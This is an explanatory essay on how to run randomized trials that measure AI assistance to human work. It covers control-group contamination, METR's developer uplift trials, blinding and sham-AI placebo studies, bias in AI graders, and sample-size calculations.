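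A guided tutor is still attractive if it also saves time or keeps students interested. But students can also use ordinary chatbots that give answers instead of hints, and under pressure they may choose those. Liu and colleagues doubt that guided tutors alone will solve the problem, because students will still be tempted to hand over the work.

### Does a lost skill matter if AI is always available?

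If AI is always available, perhaps we should care only about how well people work with it. This argument is a good one for some skills, such as long division, which few people with a calculator mind having forgotten. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that research on earlier technologies gives little support to fears of deskilling. The information scientist Kevin Crowston, whom Lenharo interviewed, hopes people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource.

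AI is not always available, though. Systems fail, and some workplaces don't have them. The colonoscopy figures can show how much this might matter. Suppose AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off, as in the Polish study if AI caused the whole decline. The gains and losses balance when AI is on for about 43% of colonoscopies:

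0.43 × 8.1 ≈ 0.57 × 6.0

On these numbers, the benefit of AI outweighs the harm from occasional outages. But if the 25.3% rate with AI at the Polish centres is more typical, detection would be lower than before AI was introduced, even if AI never failed. Averages can also understate the harm from an outage, which may affect every doctor in a hospital at once. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people did worse when AI was removed without warning, although they had relied on it for only a few minutes. Aviation has had this problem for longer, and Fortune (2025) cites evidence that professionals' overreliance on automation has made it less safe.

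Even an AI system that is always available makes mistakes, and someone has to notice them. Suppose AI gets 40 of every 1,000 programming tasks wrong. Reviewers who catch 57% of the errors, as the advanced programmers did with silent defects, would miss 17, while reviewers who catch 17%, as the beginners did, would miss 33. With a better AI that gets only 4 tasks wrong, the two groups would miss about 2 and 3. So the ability to check AI's work becomes less valuable as AI improves, unless people also trust it with more important work. For now, it is concerning that the largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial was in debugging, the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most.

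Using AI to check claims may not teach people to check them on their own. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people verified claims with AI over several weeks. They were more accurate with its help, but the judgments they made before getting that help did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over the weeks.

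Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do every calculation with fractions. An adult who has forgotten how to divide fractions still had that skill when learning algebra, unlike a child who lets AI do the work from the start. The argument that people can do without a skill because AI will always be available is therefore much weaker for beginners than for experts.

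## How can there be a control group when everyone uses AI?

If AI is almost always available, researchers will struggle to find a control group, because people who use a chatbot every day may not want to stop. A firm that gives a new AI tool to a random half of its analysts could run into four problems.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Contamination | An analyst in the control group opens a chatbot on her phone |
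| Spillover | An analyst with AI gives a colleague in the control group a template that the AI wrote |
| Failure to use the assigned tool | An analyst in the AI group never opens it |
| Refusal to take part | An analyst stays out of the trial because she might have to work without AI |

Contamination and unused tools usually make the effect of AI look smaller, but researchers can correct for this if they know how many people in each group used AI. Spillover can bias the result in either direction, and researchers can't detect it from records of who used AI. Refusal happens before random assignment, so the two groups are still comparable, but they no longer represent everyone the researchers wanted to study.

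One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating by the control group to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug. It can also be unclear what counts as AI. Another researcher pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, and that people no longer call some older tools AI. Instructions to the control group should therefore name the prohibited products and features, including any built into ordinary software.

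### How contamination dilutes the result

Suppose that using AI raises everyone's score from 50 to 60. In the AI group, 90% of people use it. In the control group, 30% use it despite their instructions. The average scores are

AI group: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59

control group: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53

The true effect of 10 points appears as a difference of 6. This intention-to-treat effect correctly measures the effect of the assignment, but it understates what AI does for someone who uses it. If 80% of the control group used AI, the difference would shrink to 1 point, even though AI would be just as useful.

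As in the Copilot trials, dividing by the difference in use recovers the effect of using AI:

complier effect = 6 / (0.9 − 0.3) = 10

This time, the formula also accounts for people in the control group who used AI anyway.

When AI helps some people more than others, the formula gives the average effect on compliers, who use AI if they are assigned to it and otherwise don't. Suppose the participants fall into three types:

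| Type | Share | Effect of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI whatever their assignment | 30% | 20 points |
| Follow their assignment (compliers) | 60% | 10 points |
| Never use AI | 10% | 0 points |

The assignment changes only what the compliers do, so the difference between the groups is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points, and the formula again gives 10. But the average effect of AI on all the participants is 12 points (0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 10). The trial can't measure the 20-point effect because the people who refuse to give up AI used it in both groups. This is a serious gap if they are also the people who benefit most from it.

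The formula assumes that random assignment makes the groups comparable, that one person's assignment doesn't affect another person's result, and that nobody would use AI only if told not to. It also assumes that assignment affects scores only by changing who uses AI, an assumption that is easy to violate. If people in the control group are annoyed at losing AI and score 1 point lower as a result, the difference becomes 7 points and the formula gives 7 / 0.6, or 11.7.

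Dividing by the difference in use also magnifies random error, as it did in the Copilot trials. If use differs by only 10 percentage points, dividing makes the standard error ten times as large, so even a big trial may give an estimate too imprecise to be useful.

Researchers also have to know who used AI. If only 10% of the control group admit to using AI when 30% did, the formula gives 6 / 0.8, or 7.5 points, and AI looks less useful than it is. Recording only whether someone used AI can also mislead, because it treats someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who worked with an agent all day.

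Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested removing people who break the rules, but this can make the result less accurate. Suppose the 30% who always use AI are also better at the job, scoring 60 without AI and 70 with it, while everyone else scores 50 and 60. The AI group averages 62 and the control group 56, so the difference is still 6. Removing the rule-breakers from the control group lowers its average to 50 and raises the difference to 12, which is more than the true effect of 10. The AI group still includes people who would have broken the rules if they had been in the control group, but nobody can identify them because they were allowed to use AI. It is better to keep everyone in the analysis and use the information about rule-breaking in the formula.

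The formula doesn't correct for spillover. If AI-written templates improve the control group's work, the trial will understate the benefit of AI. But if programmers with AI submit so much code that reviewers in the control group fall behind on their own work, the trial will overstate it.

### METR's second trial of programmers

Refusal caused the most problems when METR tried to update its early-2025 trial, in which experienced developers had been slower with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new experiment, which began in August 2025. It included 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Their median experience was 10 years. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and less mature projects than those in the first trial.

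The developers again listed their tasks before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. But many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do much of a task on their own. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

| Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
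| 47 new participants | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Neither result is statistically significant. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, compared with 19% more in the first trial, but only 10 of the original 16 came back, and they may differ from those who didn't. Partly because of what participants said in interviews, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more than before, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

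The main problem was that more developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they chose themselves. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The lower pay probably put some people off too, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more. The two effects are hard to separate because both the pay and the tools changed between the trials. Offering a random half of the developers $150 would have shown how much the pay mattered.

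Developers who did join could still keep tasks out of the trial. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 60% of the time on 40 of them and 5% on the rest. The average saving is

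0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 27%

If the developer withholds those 40 tasks, the trial will find a saving of about 5%. Adding more tasks of the kind the developer is willing to submit would only make that estimate more precise. Statistical adjustment can't recover the missing 22 points either, because the trial has no data on the withheld tasks. If researchers know only that 40% of the tasks are missing and that AI saves 5% on the others, the overall saving could be 3% if AI saves nothing on the missing tasks, or 39% if it saves 90% on them.

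METR therefore regards its estimates as likely lower bounds on the benefit of AI. This seems right, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. If they were only guessing, holding back tasks would not systematically lower the estimate. Developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI saved them time overall, so we shouldn't trust their judgment completely. Still, someone who expects a task to take two hours with AI and 20 without it is unlikely to be wrong about which is faster. The size of the bias is harder to judge. The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, not of tasks, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks were missing.

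Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. This is worse than withholding tasks beforehand, because it can make the two sets of completed tasks different even though the assignment was random. If developers abandon no-AI tasks that turn out harder than expected, the ones they complete will be easier than the completed AI tasks, and AI will look less useful than it is. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts won't fully correct this, because they made the forecasts before discovering how hard the tasks were.

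Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. Suppose a task would take a developer 50 minutes without AI. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions, does unrelated work for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task takes 20% longer from start to finish, but the developer spends 60% less time working on it. Some participants told METR that they struggled to report their time for this reason. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had AI, so the times being compared weren't always for equivalent work. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

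### Ways to keep a control group

Researchers can make it harder for the control group to use AI. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted Chromebooks, blocking AI websites on the network, and scheduling the two groups at different times so that they don't meet. These measures suit a short laboratory session better than months of ordinary work. They also don't stop people from refusing to take part, and strict monitoring may lead more people to refuse.

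Paying participants for good results makes a trial more realistic, because people at work usually have reasons to do well, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Several of the interviewed researchers preferred to design rewards that encourage people to follow the rules, rather than rely on catching those who don't.

A cheaper measure is an amnesty, in which participants can admit after the trial to breaking the rules and still receive full pay. Some people will still keep quiet, so the answers are more convincing when software logs support them. But an imperfect estimate of contamination is better than assuming there was none.

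Cluster randomization limits spillover between close colleagues, but it doesn't stop people from using their own chatbot accounts. A team may also resent working without AI when another team has it.

METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to take part. The comparison would also be less precise.

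METR also suggests running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. This seems promising, because giving up AI for a day is a much smaller sacrifice than giving it up for half of one's work over several months. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) included a hypothetical question about willingness to accept, the economists' term for the smallest payment someone would take to give something up. Answers to such questions could help researchers set the pay for a trial and learn whether the people who would join at that pay differ from those who would want far more.

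#### Encouraging use at random

Researchers can use a randomized encouragement design, in which everyone may use AI but a randomly chosen half are encouraged to, for example with free training, a subscription or reminders. The researchers compare the outcomes of everyone who was encouraged with those of everyone who wasn't, then divide the difference by the difference in AI use between the two groups. Nobody has to give up a tool they like, so refusal should be less of a problem.

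This works best while many people are still undecided about AI. If encouragement raises use from 40% to 60%, dividing by 0.2 makes the standard error five times as large, which may be acceptable in a big trial. If use is already 90% and rises only to 95%, the standard error becomes 20 times as large. The result also applies only to people the encouragement persuaded, who may benefit less than enthusiasts who had been using AI for years. If training also teaches people better ways of working in general, the estimated effect of AI will include that improvement.

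Where almost everyone already uses AI, researchers could offer randomly chosen people money to stop using it for a week. They would learn about people who are willing to stop at that price. However, the payment might also affect how hard people work, which would violate the assumption that the offer affects outcomes only by changing people's use of AI.

#### Using a staggered rollout

Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this an underused opportunity, because a company could choose at random who gets the tool first, at little extra cost. The people still waiting are a natural control group, and they have less reason to object because they are not giving anything up.

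Sometimes a company has already fixed the order of a rollout for practical reasons, such as limited server capacity in some regions. Researchers may still learn from it, but they have to argue that the order had nothing to do with how much people would benefit. If the keenest teams went first, self-selection would again bias the comparison.

The control group also disappears once everyone has the tool, as soon happened at the electronics manufacturer that tested Copilot. A rollout therefore can't measure the effect of a year's use unless some people wait a year for the tool. If the people waiting already use other AI systems, the trial measures what the new tool adds to those systems.

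### Fixed tasks and the choice of baseline

METR's developers could withhold tasks because they chose which ones to submit. If researchers assign everyone the same task, as in the Google trial, participants can't leave out the tasks where AI would help most. People may still refuse to join, and the researchers have to decide which tasks to assign.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer therefore completes 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

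| Tasks used for the comparison | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical day before AI | 8 | 4.8 | 67% |
| A typical day with AI | 24 | 8 | 200% |

As with the researcher's interactive chart, the 200% overstates the gain in value. But 67% is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises by 124%.

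More generally, METR argues that the gain in value is at least as large as the gain on old tasks and no larger than the gain on new tasks. This assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly, and METR acknowledges that the order can reverse when they don't. A trial that uses typical tasks from 2021 will therefore probably understate how much AI adds, while one that uses the tasks people now do with AI will probably overstate it.

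The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes having no control group. Researchers would estimate how long each of a set of tasks takes an unaided person, then time people doing them with the latest AI. One example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would have taken an engineer 80 hours in 2022. This avoids the problems of participants refusing to work without AI and control groups using it anyway, but any error in the estimate throws off the measured speed-up by the same factor. For an engineer who finishes in 8 hours with AI, the speed-up is tenfold if the 80-hour estimate is right, but fivefold if the true figure is 40 hours.

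The estimate of unaided time matters much less when comparing one AI model with another. If people take 8 hours with an old model and 4 hours with a new one, the new one makes them twice as fast whether the unaided time is 40 hours or 80. So researchers comparing models don't need anyone to work without AI, or even to guess how long that would take.

### A newer model against an older one

METR's latest experiment uses this approach. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to do the same task, which was to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training).

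People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The speed-up is therefore

8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

The design solves several of the problems in METR's previous trial. Participants can't hold back tasks, and people who dislike working without AI have no reason to avoid the trial. Some may still be disappointed to get the older model, or try to use the newer one on the side, but both problems are probably smaller than they would be with no AI. Counting only the time a person actively works also avoids treating an agent's running time as human work. But a model could then look better because it runs for longer while the person does something else, so the waiting time and computing costs matter too.

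A speed-up of 1.8 doesn't mean that the final scripts ran 1.8 times as fast. Most of the easy improvements to a script may come in the first few hours, after which the Opus 4.6 group could need many more hours to make up a small difference in performance. The ratio also comes from a single task, where people can measure the result by running the script. METR presents the experiment as a test of the method, and it would be a mistake to apply the 1.8 to AI research in general.

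The larger limitation, as with Beam and Kimi K3, is that the trial doesn't show how either model compares with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made them half as fast, they would still be about 10% slower with Fable 5 than alone. The second possibility seems unlikely for this task, but comparing the two models can't rule it out.

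Researchers could try to link a series of such trials back to one that had a control group without AI. If three successive models each made people 1.5 times as fast as the model before, the total gain would be about 3.4-fold. But this works only if the people and tasks are similar throughout. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three estimates were 20% too high, the total would be 73% too high. METR's early-2025 trial is a poor starting point because the developers in it were fixing and extending their own projects rather than speeding up a training script.

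Comparing two models also hides any harm they share. If people stop checking their work carefully when they use either model, both groups will make more mistakes than unaided workers, but the difference between the groups may be zero. The same is true if both models prevent people from learning. A company needs to know about these shared harms when deciding how much of its work to hand over to AI, though perhaps not when deciding whether to pay for a newer model.

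A third group that works without AI would help, and some people would probably agree to work that way for eight hours if the pay were good enough. But if years of relying on AI have weakened people's skills, the third group would show how much they lose without AI now, which could be more than they gained when they started using it.

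## What can be blinded?

Blinding means keeping participants, graders or analysts unaware of who is in which condition. Drug trials usually blind participants with a placebo, a dummy pill that looks like the real one. In a trial of AI assistance, people working without AI know they don't have it, and a dummy chatbot wouldn't hide this because they would find out as soon as they asked it a question.

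Participants' knowledge of whether they have AI assistance can change the result even if the AI's output is useless. People with a new tool may work harder because it interests them, or less hard because they expect it to do the work. They may also feel more confident, and report a success because they think the researchers want one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging active time, AI queries and revisions, which helps show whether one group tried harder. Self-reports are harder to check and can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's first trial of programmers.

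### Participants, supervisors, graders and analysts

Participants are the hardest to blind. Researchers can hide which of two models someone is using by giving both the same interface, though regular users may recognize a model by its style or speed. They can also hide the comparison itself, so that participants can't be disappointed about being in the control group. *Computer-generated structured electronic medical records are preferable to conventional medical records* describes a Finnish hospital study in which emergency physicians examined patients and dictated notes as usual without knowing that the study existed. Staff heard about a different, older study instead.

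Supervisors (session staff, or managers in a workplace trial) can usually see who has AI. They might explain the task more enthusiastically to the AI group, but written instructions limit this. They might also give that group harder work, which a trial can limit by fixing the list of tasks before random assignment, as METR did. Different people can also set up participants' computers and answer their questions, so that whoever answers is less likely to know who has AI.

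Graders are much easier to blind, because they can judge the work without meeting the people who did it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using graders with no other part in the study. Blinding is simplest when the work is a measurement that looks the same whoever made it. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) could therefore blind its comparison of AI with ultrasound specialists.

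Analysts can almost always work blind. A colleague relabels the "AI" and "control" groups "A" and "B", and also has to remove chat logs and other data that would reveal which is which. The analysts then decide how to handle outliers, missing data and participants who broke the rules before they learn which group had AI.

### Telling people they have AI when they don't

In a sham-AI experiment, researchers tell people that an AI system is helping them when it isn't. This works only if the AI is supposed to act in the background. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to solve two sets of 40 word puzzles online. For one set, they said that an AI would read each person's heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. In fact there was no AI, and nothing adjusted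 the difficulty. Half of the people did this set first, and the rest did it second.

The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 either way (61.2% and 60.8%), but afterwards they still rated their performance higher with the AI. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to 6 percentage points for the effect on puzzles solved, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect.

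People who expected more from the sham AI tended to do better with it (correlation of 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues take as partial evidence that expectations matter. But they didn't randomize how strongly each person believed in the AI, so practice could also explain the correlation. Someone who got the sham set second, after practising on the other, might both expect to do better and do better.

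Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower expectations as well as raise them in *AI enhances our performance*. Participants identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, while electrodes on one hand supposedly let an AI adapt the pace to their stress. The researchers told one group that the AI improved performance and the other that it was unreliable and worsened performance. Both groups expected to do better with the AI. In an online follow-up, participants who had to show they understood the negative description no longer expected more correct answers, but they still expected to be faster. A warning therefore doesn't reliably remove high expectations.

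von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave students an ordinary computer mouse and told them in two of three rounds that AI was improving its movements. For one of those rounds, the students also rested a hand on a fake sensor. The table compares the results of these experiments.

| Experiment | People analysed | Beliefs about the sham AI | Performance |
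|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, separate groups | 255 | One of two sham systems significantly raised expectations | 71% and 68% of puzzles solved with the sham systems, 71% without |
| Kosch and colleagues, same people | 75 | About 3 more puzzles solved out of 40 | 61% solved with and without |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 for performance | About 13 more correct answers out of 200 | 90.1% correct with, 89.4% without; 7 milliseconds faster |
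| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | Better performance | No significant difference in speed or accuracy |

Only Kloft and colleagues found an effect on performance, and it was tiny. It was no smaller among people who later said they hadn't believed in the AI, which would be surprising if belief had caused it. However, the researchers asked about belief only after revealing the deception, when some people may have been reluctant to admit that it had fooled them.

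Labeling help as AI-written can change how well people perform. In *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024), students scored significantly higher when their tips were labeled as written by a language model, whether or not they were. The paper suggests that students read those tips more carefully.

Expectation therefore seems to affect what people say about their performance more reliably than the performance itself. It could plausibly explain the 2-point gain in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, but hardly the 27.5-point gain in the Pakistani trial of GPT-4o. The lower exhaustion that physicians reported with AI scribes is more open to doubt. But sham-AI experiments involve short, simple tasks, and expectations might matter more over months of real work, when people can choose how much to attempt.

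### How graders recognize AI-assisted work

Removing names from reports doesn't blind a grader who can recognize AI-assisted writing from its length, headings or stock phrases. The grader's opinion of AI may then raise or lower the score. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites research in which readers rated replies to people with everyday mental health problems. When readers learned who had written the replies, they rated the human ones higher, but their ratings of ChatGPT's barely changed.

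Researchers can put all the work into a common format, with the same font, headings and maximum length, and delete metadata such as the author and editing time. They should also mix the two groups' work in random order, because graders may become stricter as they go. But if AI helps people organize a report clearly, reformatting may hide that benefit. Researchers can address this by having different graders score the original and reformatted versions.

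After scoring, graders can guess which condition each piece of work came from. Suppose half of 100 reports are from the AI group and the graders guess correctly for 70. If they recognized a share k of the reports and guessed at random on the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.7

and k is 0.4, so they recognized about 40 reports. But if AI makes reports better, graders who guess "AI" for every good report will often be right without noticing anything about the style. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026), which discusses similar guesses in medical trials, recommends recording people's confidence and reasons too. "It has ChatGPT's headings" is evidence of failed blinding, while "the analysis is better" may just be the effect the trial is trying to measure. For a more direct test, researchers can show the same report to different graders with randomly chosen labels and see whether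 the label changes the score.

Agreement statistics show whether graders apply the same standard. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between pieces of work / total variance in scores

*Principles and Guidelines* suggests a minimum reliability of about 0.70. If single graders reach only 0.5, averaging the scores of three raises the reliability to (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 0.75. High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because two graders who both reward long reports will agree with each other and may both overrate the AI group. Blinding can't solve this problem, since they would reward length even without knowing which group wrote each report. Checking each report for specific errors, as in the legal and consulting examples, is a better defence.

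### AI models as graders

A language model can grade thousands of reports cheaply, but it may favour text like its own. In a trial, this bias would distort the comparison, because the AI group's work usually contains more AI-written text. The bias varies greatly between models. On one set of test questions, *UDA* (2025) found that it ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers relative to other graders.

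A model that gives its own text higher scores isn't necessarily biased, since the text may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the model's scores with "gold" judgments, which stand in for the true quality. Researchers can do something similar in a trial by having blinded human experts grade a random sample. Suppose the average scores are

| Grader | AI group | Control group | Difference |
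|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| AI model | 78 | 70 | 8 |

The model scores both groups higher than the experts do, by 8 points for the group with AI and 2 points for the group without it. If the experts are right, the model's scores exaggerate the benefit of AI by 6 points. A check of overall agreement between the model and the experts could easily miss this.

Grading with a different model from the one the participants used should help, but both models may favour the same style. Hiding the author's identity isn't always enough either. *UDA* reports that large models favour their own answers when the answers are anonymous, and do so less when the names are visible. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites studies that found other biases, in which models favoured longer answers or changed their choice between two answers when researchers swapped the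 order. Researchers can cancel out the order effect by having the model grade each pair in both orders, but they still need human scores to detect the bias towards longer answers.

### Equivalent interfaces

If the AI group gets better software as well as AI, blinded grading won't separate the effects of the two. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic assistant that asks doctors to list three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, before an AI comments on them. The control group types its answer into an empty box. If graders award most of their points for evidence, as graders did in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, the AI group could score higher because the software asked for evidence, even if the AI's comments didn't help.

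| What doctors use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Empty box | 60 |
| Checklist without AI | 70 |
| Checklist with AI | 71 |

In a trial comparing only the first and last versions, the AI would appear to add 11 points, although 10 of them come from the checklist, which the hospital could have provided on paper. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface with the same layout and information but no AI features.

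The Finnish hospital's new records system is a real example of such a checklist. Physicians answer set questions about patients with acute abdominal pain, and the program turns their choices into text without a language model. As the study's title says, the resulting records were preferable to conventional ones.

A checklist that improves records may not improve diagnoses. Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson (2015), in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, studied 3,073 patients with acute abdominal pain at a Swedish hospital that used a structured form. The first diagnosis was correct in 54% of cases, compared with 58% of 790 cases in the year before the form was introduced. The comparison wasn't randomized, so it doesn't show that the form did harm, but it is a reason to test a checklist rather than assume it works.

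### Is expectation a bias or part of the effect?

Paskov and colleagues describe how researchers can either try to remove the effect of participants' expectations as a bias or accept it as part of how people really use AI. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to measure what the model's output contributes, or to compare trials that described the AI to participants in different ways. But an employer who introduces AI will tell the staff about it, and any resulting extra effort or misplaced confidence will affect their work.

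A trial could measure both by randomizing what people have and what they believe they have. Suppose the average scores are

| | Told they have no AI help | Told they have AI help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 50 | 52 |
| AI help | 57 | 60 |

The employer should care about the 10-point difference between 50 and 60. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of the AI's output should compare people with the same belief, which gives an equally correct answer of 7 or 8 points.

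Researchers can vary what participants are told about the source of their help only when the AI's help could have come from somewhere else. Hlynsson and colleagues did this in a nine-week online therapy programme for social anxiety. Of the 263 participants, 176 received written feedback, either from a human therapist or from an AI model whose drafts a psychologist checked. The researchers told some of these 176 the truth about the source and misled the others. The therapists didn't know what each participant had been told, so they couldn't adjust their feedback to match.

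Before treatment, participants found the therapy more credible if they imagined a human giving the feedback. But neither the feedback's real source nor its believed source had a detectable effect on their symptoms. The trial stopped early, with about 44 people in each combination of the two, so it could have missed a meaningful effect. Participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, and only about 20% asked afterwards who had written their feedback.

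Disappointment in the control group, unlike high hopes in the AI group, biases the answer even to the employer's question. It inflates the measured gain, but staff at a firm that had never offered AI would have nothing to be disappointed about. *How to set up a psychedelic study* (2025) reports that patients on placebo improved less in trials of psychedelics than in trials of the antidepressant escitalopram, perhaps because they were disappointed to realize they had missed out on the drug. Researchers can soften the disappointment by promising the control group access to the AI after the trial.

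## How large must a trial be, and what does it cost?

A perfectly randomized and blinded trial can still miss a real effect if it has too few participants. A trial's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the standardized effect, d, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and AI raises the average by 6, then d is 0.3. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

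n = 2(z for significance + z for power)² / d²

For the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 and a power of 80%, the two values of z are 1.96 and 0.84. The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is √(2/n) standard deviations. A difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a trial to find a significant difference 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that.

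| Standardized effect, d | People per group, p < 0.05 | People per group, p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 666 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 42 |

Because the sample-size formula divides by the square of d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Anything that dilutes the effect therefore makes the trial more expensive. If contamination shrinks a difference from 10 points to 6, the trial needs 2.8 times as many people.

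*Principles and Guidelines* recommends planning for an effect size (d) of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better guide. It also recommends the stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. Suppose researchers test 100 AI tools, of which only 10 have any effect. With 80% power, they will detect 8 of the 10. At the 0.05 threshold, they will also get significant results for about 4.5 of the 90 tools that do nothing, so more than a third of their findings will be false. At the 0.005 threshold, with the same power, about 5% of their findings will be false.

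The stricter threshold requires about 70% more people, though, and researchers who can't recruit them will miss more real effects. With 175 people per group and a d of 0.3, power falls from 80% to 50%. In a trial of whether a chatbot helps novices do something dangerous, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm, so the usual threshold makes more sense.

Many existing trials are too small to detect modest effects under either threshold. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the researchers they interviewed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants. The median was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. If 110 people are split evenly into two groups and each person contributes one result, the trial has 80% power only for a d of at least 0.53. For a d of 0.3, its power is about 35%.

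Such a trial will also exaggerate the effect whenever it finds one. With 55 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.37 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.3, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least a quarter too high. This may be one reason replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals, according to research cited in *Principles and Guidelines*.

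A small trial can be enough when the effect is large. The Pakistani trial of GPT-4o had only 58 physicians, but its estimated effect of 27.5 points was clearly above zero. However, readers may mistake a non-significant result from a small trial for evidence that AI makes no difference.

### Several cases from each person

Researchers can get more data by giving each participant several cases, but these provide less information than the same number of cases from different people. If each person works on m cases, and the correlation between results from the same person is r, the number of cases needed grows by a factor of

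1 + (m − 1)r

If the correlation r between cases from the same person is 0, every case counts in full. If r is 1, the factor equals m, the number of cases per person, and extra cases from the same person add nothing. With 20 cases per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so a trial that needed 175 independent cases per group now needs about 508. Each group then needs 26 people instead of 175 people doing one case each, but it must complete almost three times as many cases.

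When each person handles many cases, even a very low correlation between the outcomes of one person's cases can noticeably increase the sample size a trial needs. In the Penda trial, Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinical officer and assumed the required sample size would grow by a factor of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. A correlation of 0.02 would have raised the factor to 2.8.

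The formula applies when each person stays in one condition. It would overstate the number of tasks needed in a trial like METR's, where people worked both with and without AI. But AI may help some people much more than others, so 16 developers are still a small sample however many tasks they complete.

### Rare outcomes

Many of the outcomes that matter most in medicine either happen or don't. If p₀ is the probability of the outcome without AI and p₁ the probability with it, each group needs

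n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

people for 80% power. Suppose AI prevents a quarter of bad outcomes. If those outcomes affect 20% of patients without AI, the trial needs about 900 people per group. If they affect 2%, it needs 10,800, and if they affect 0.2%, it needs 110,000.

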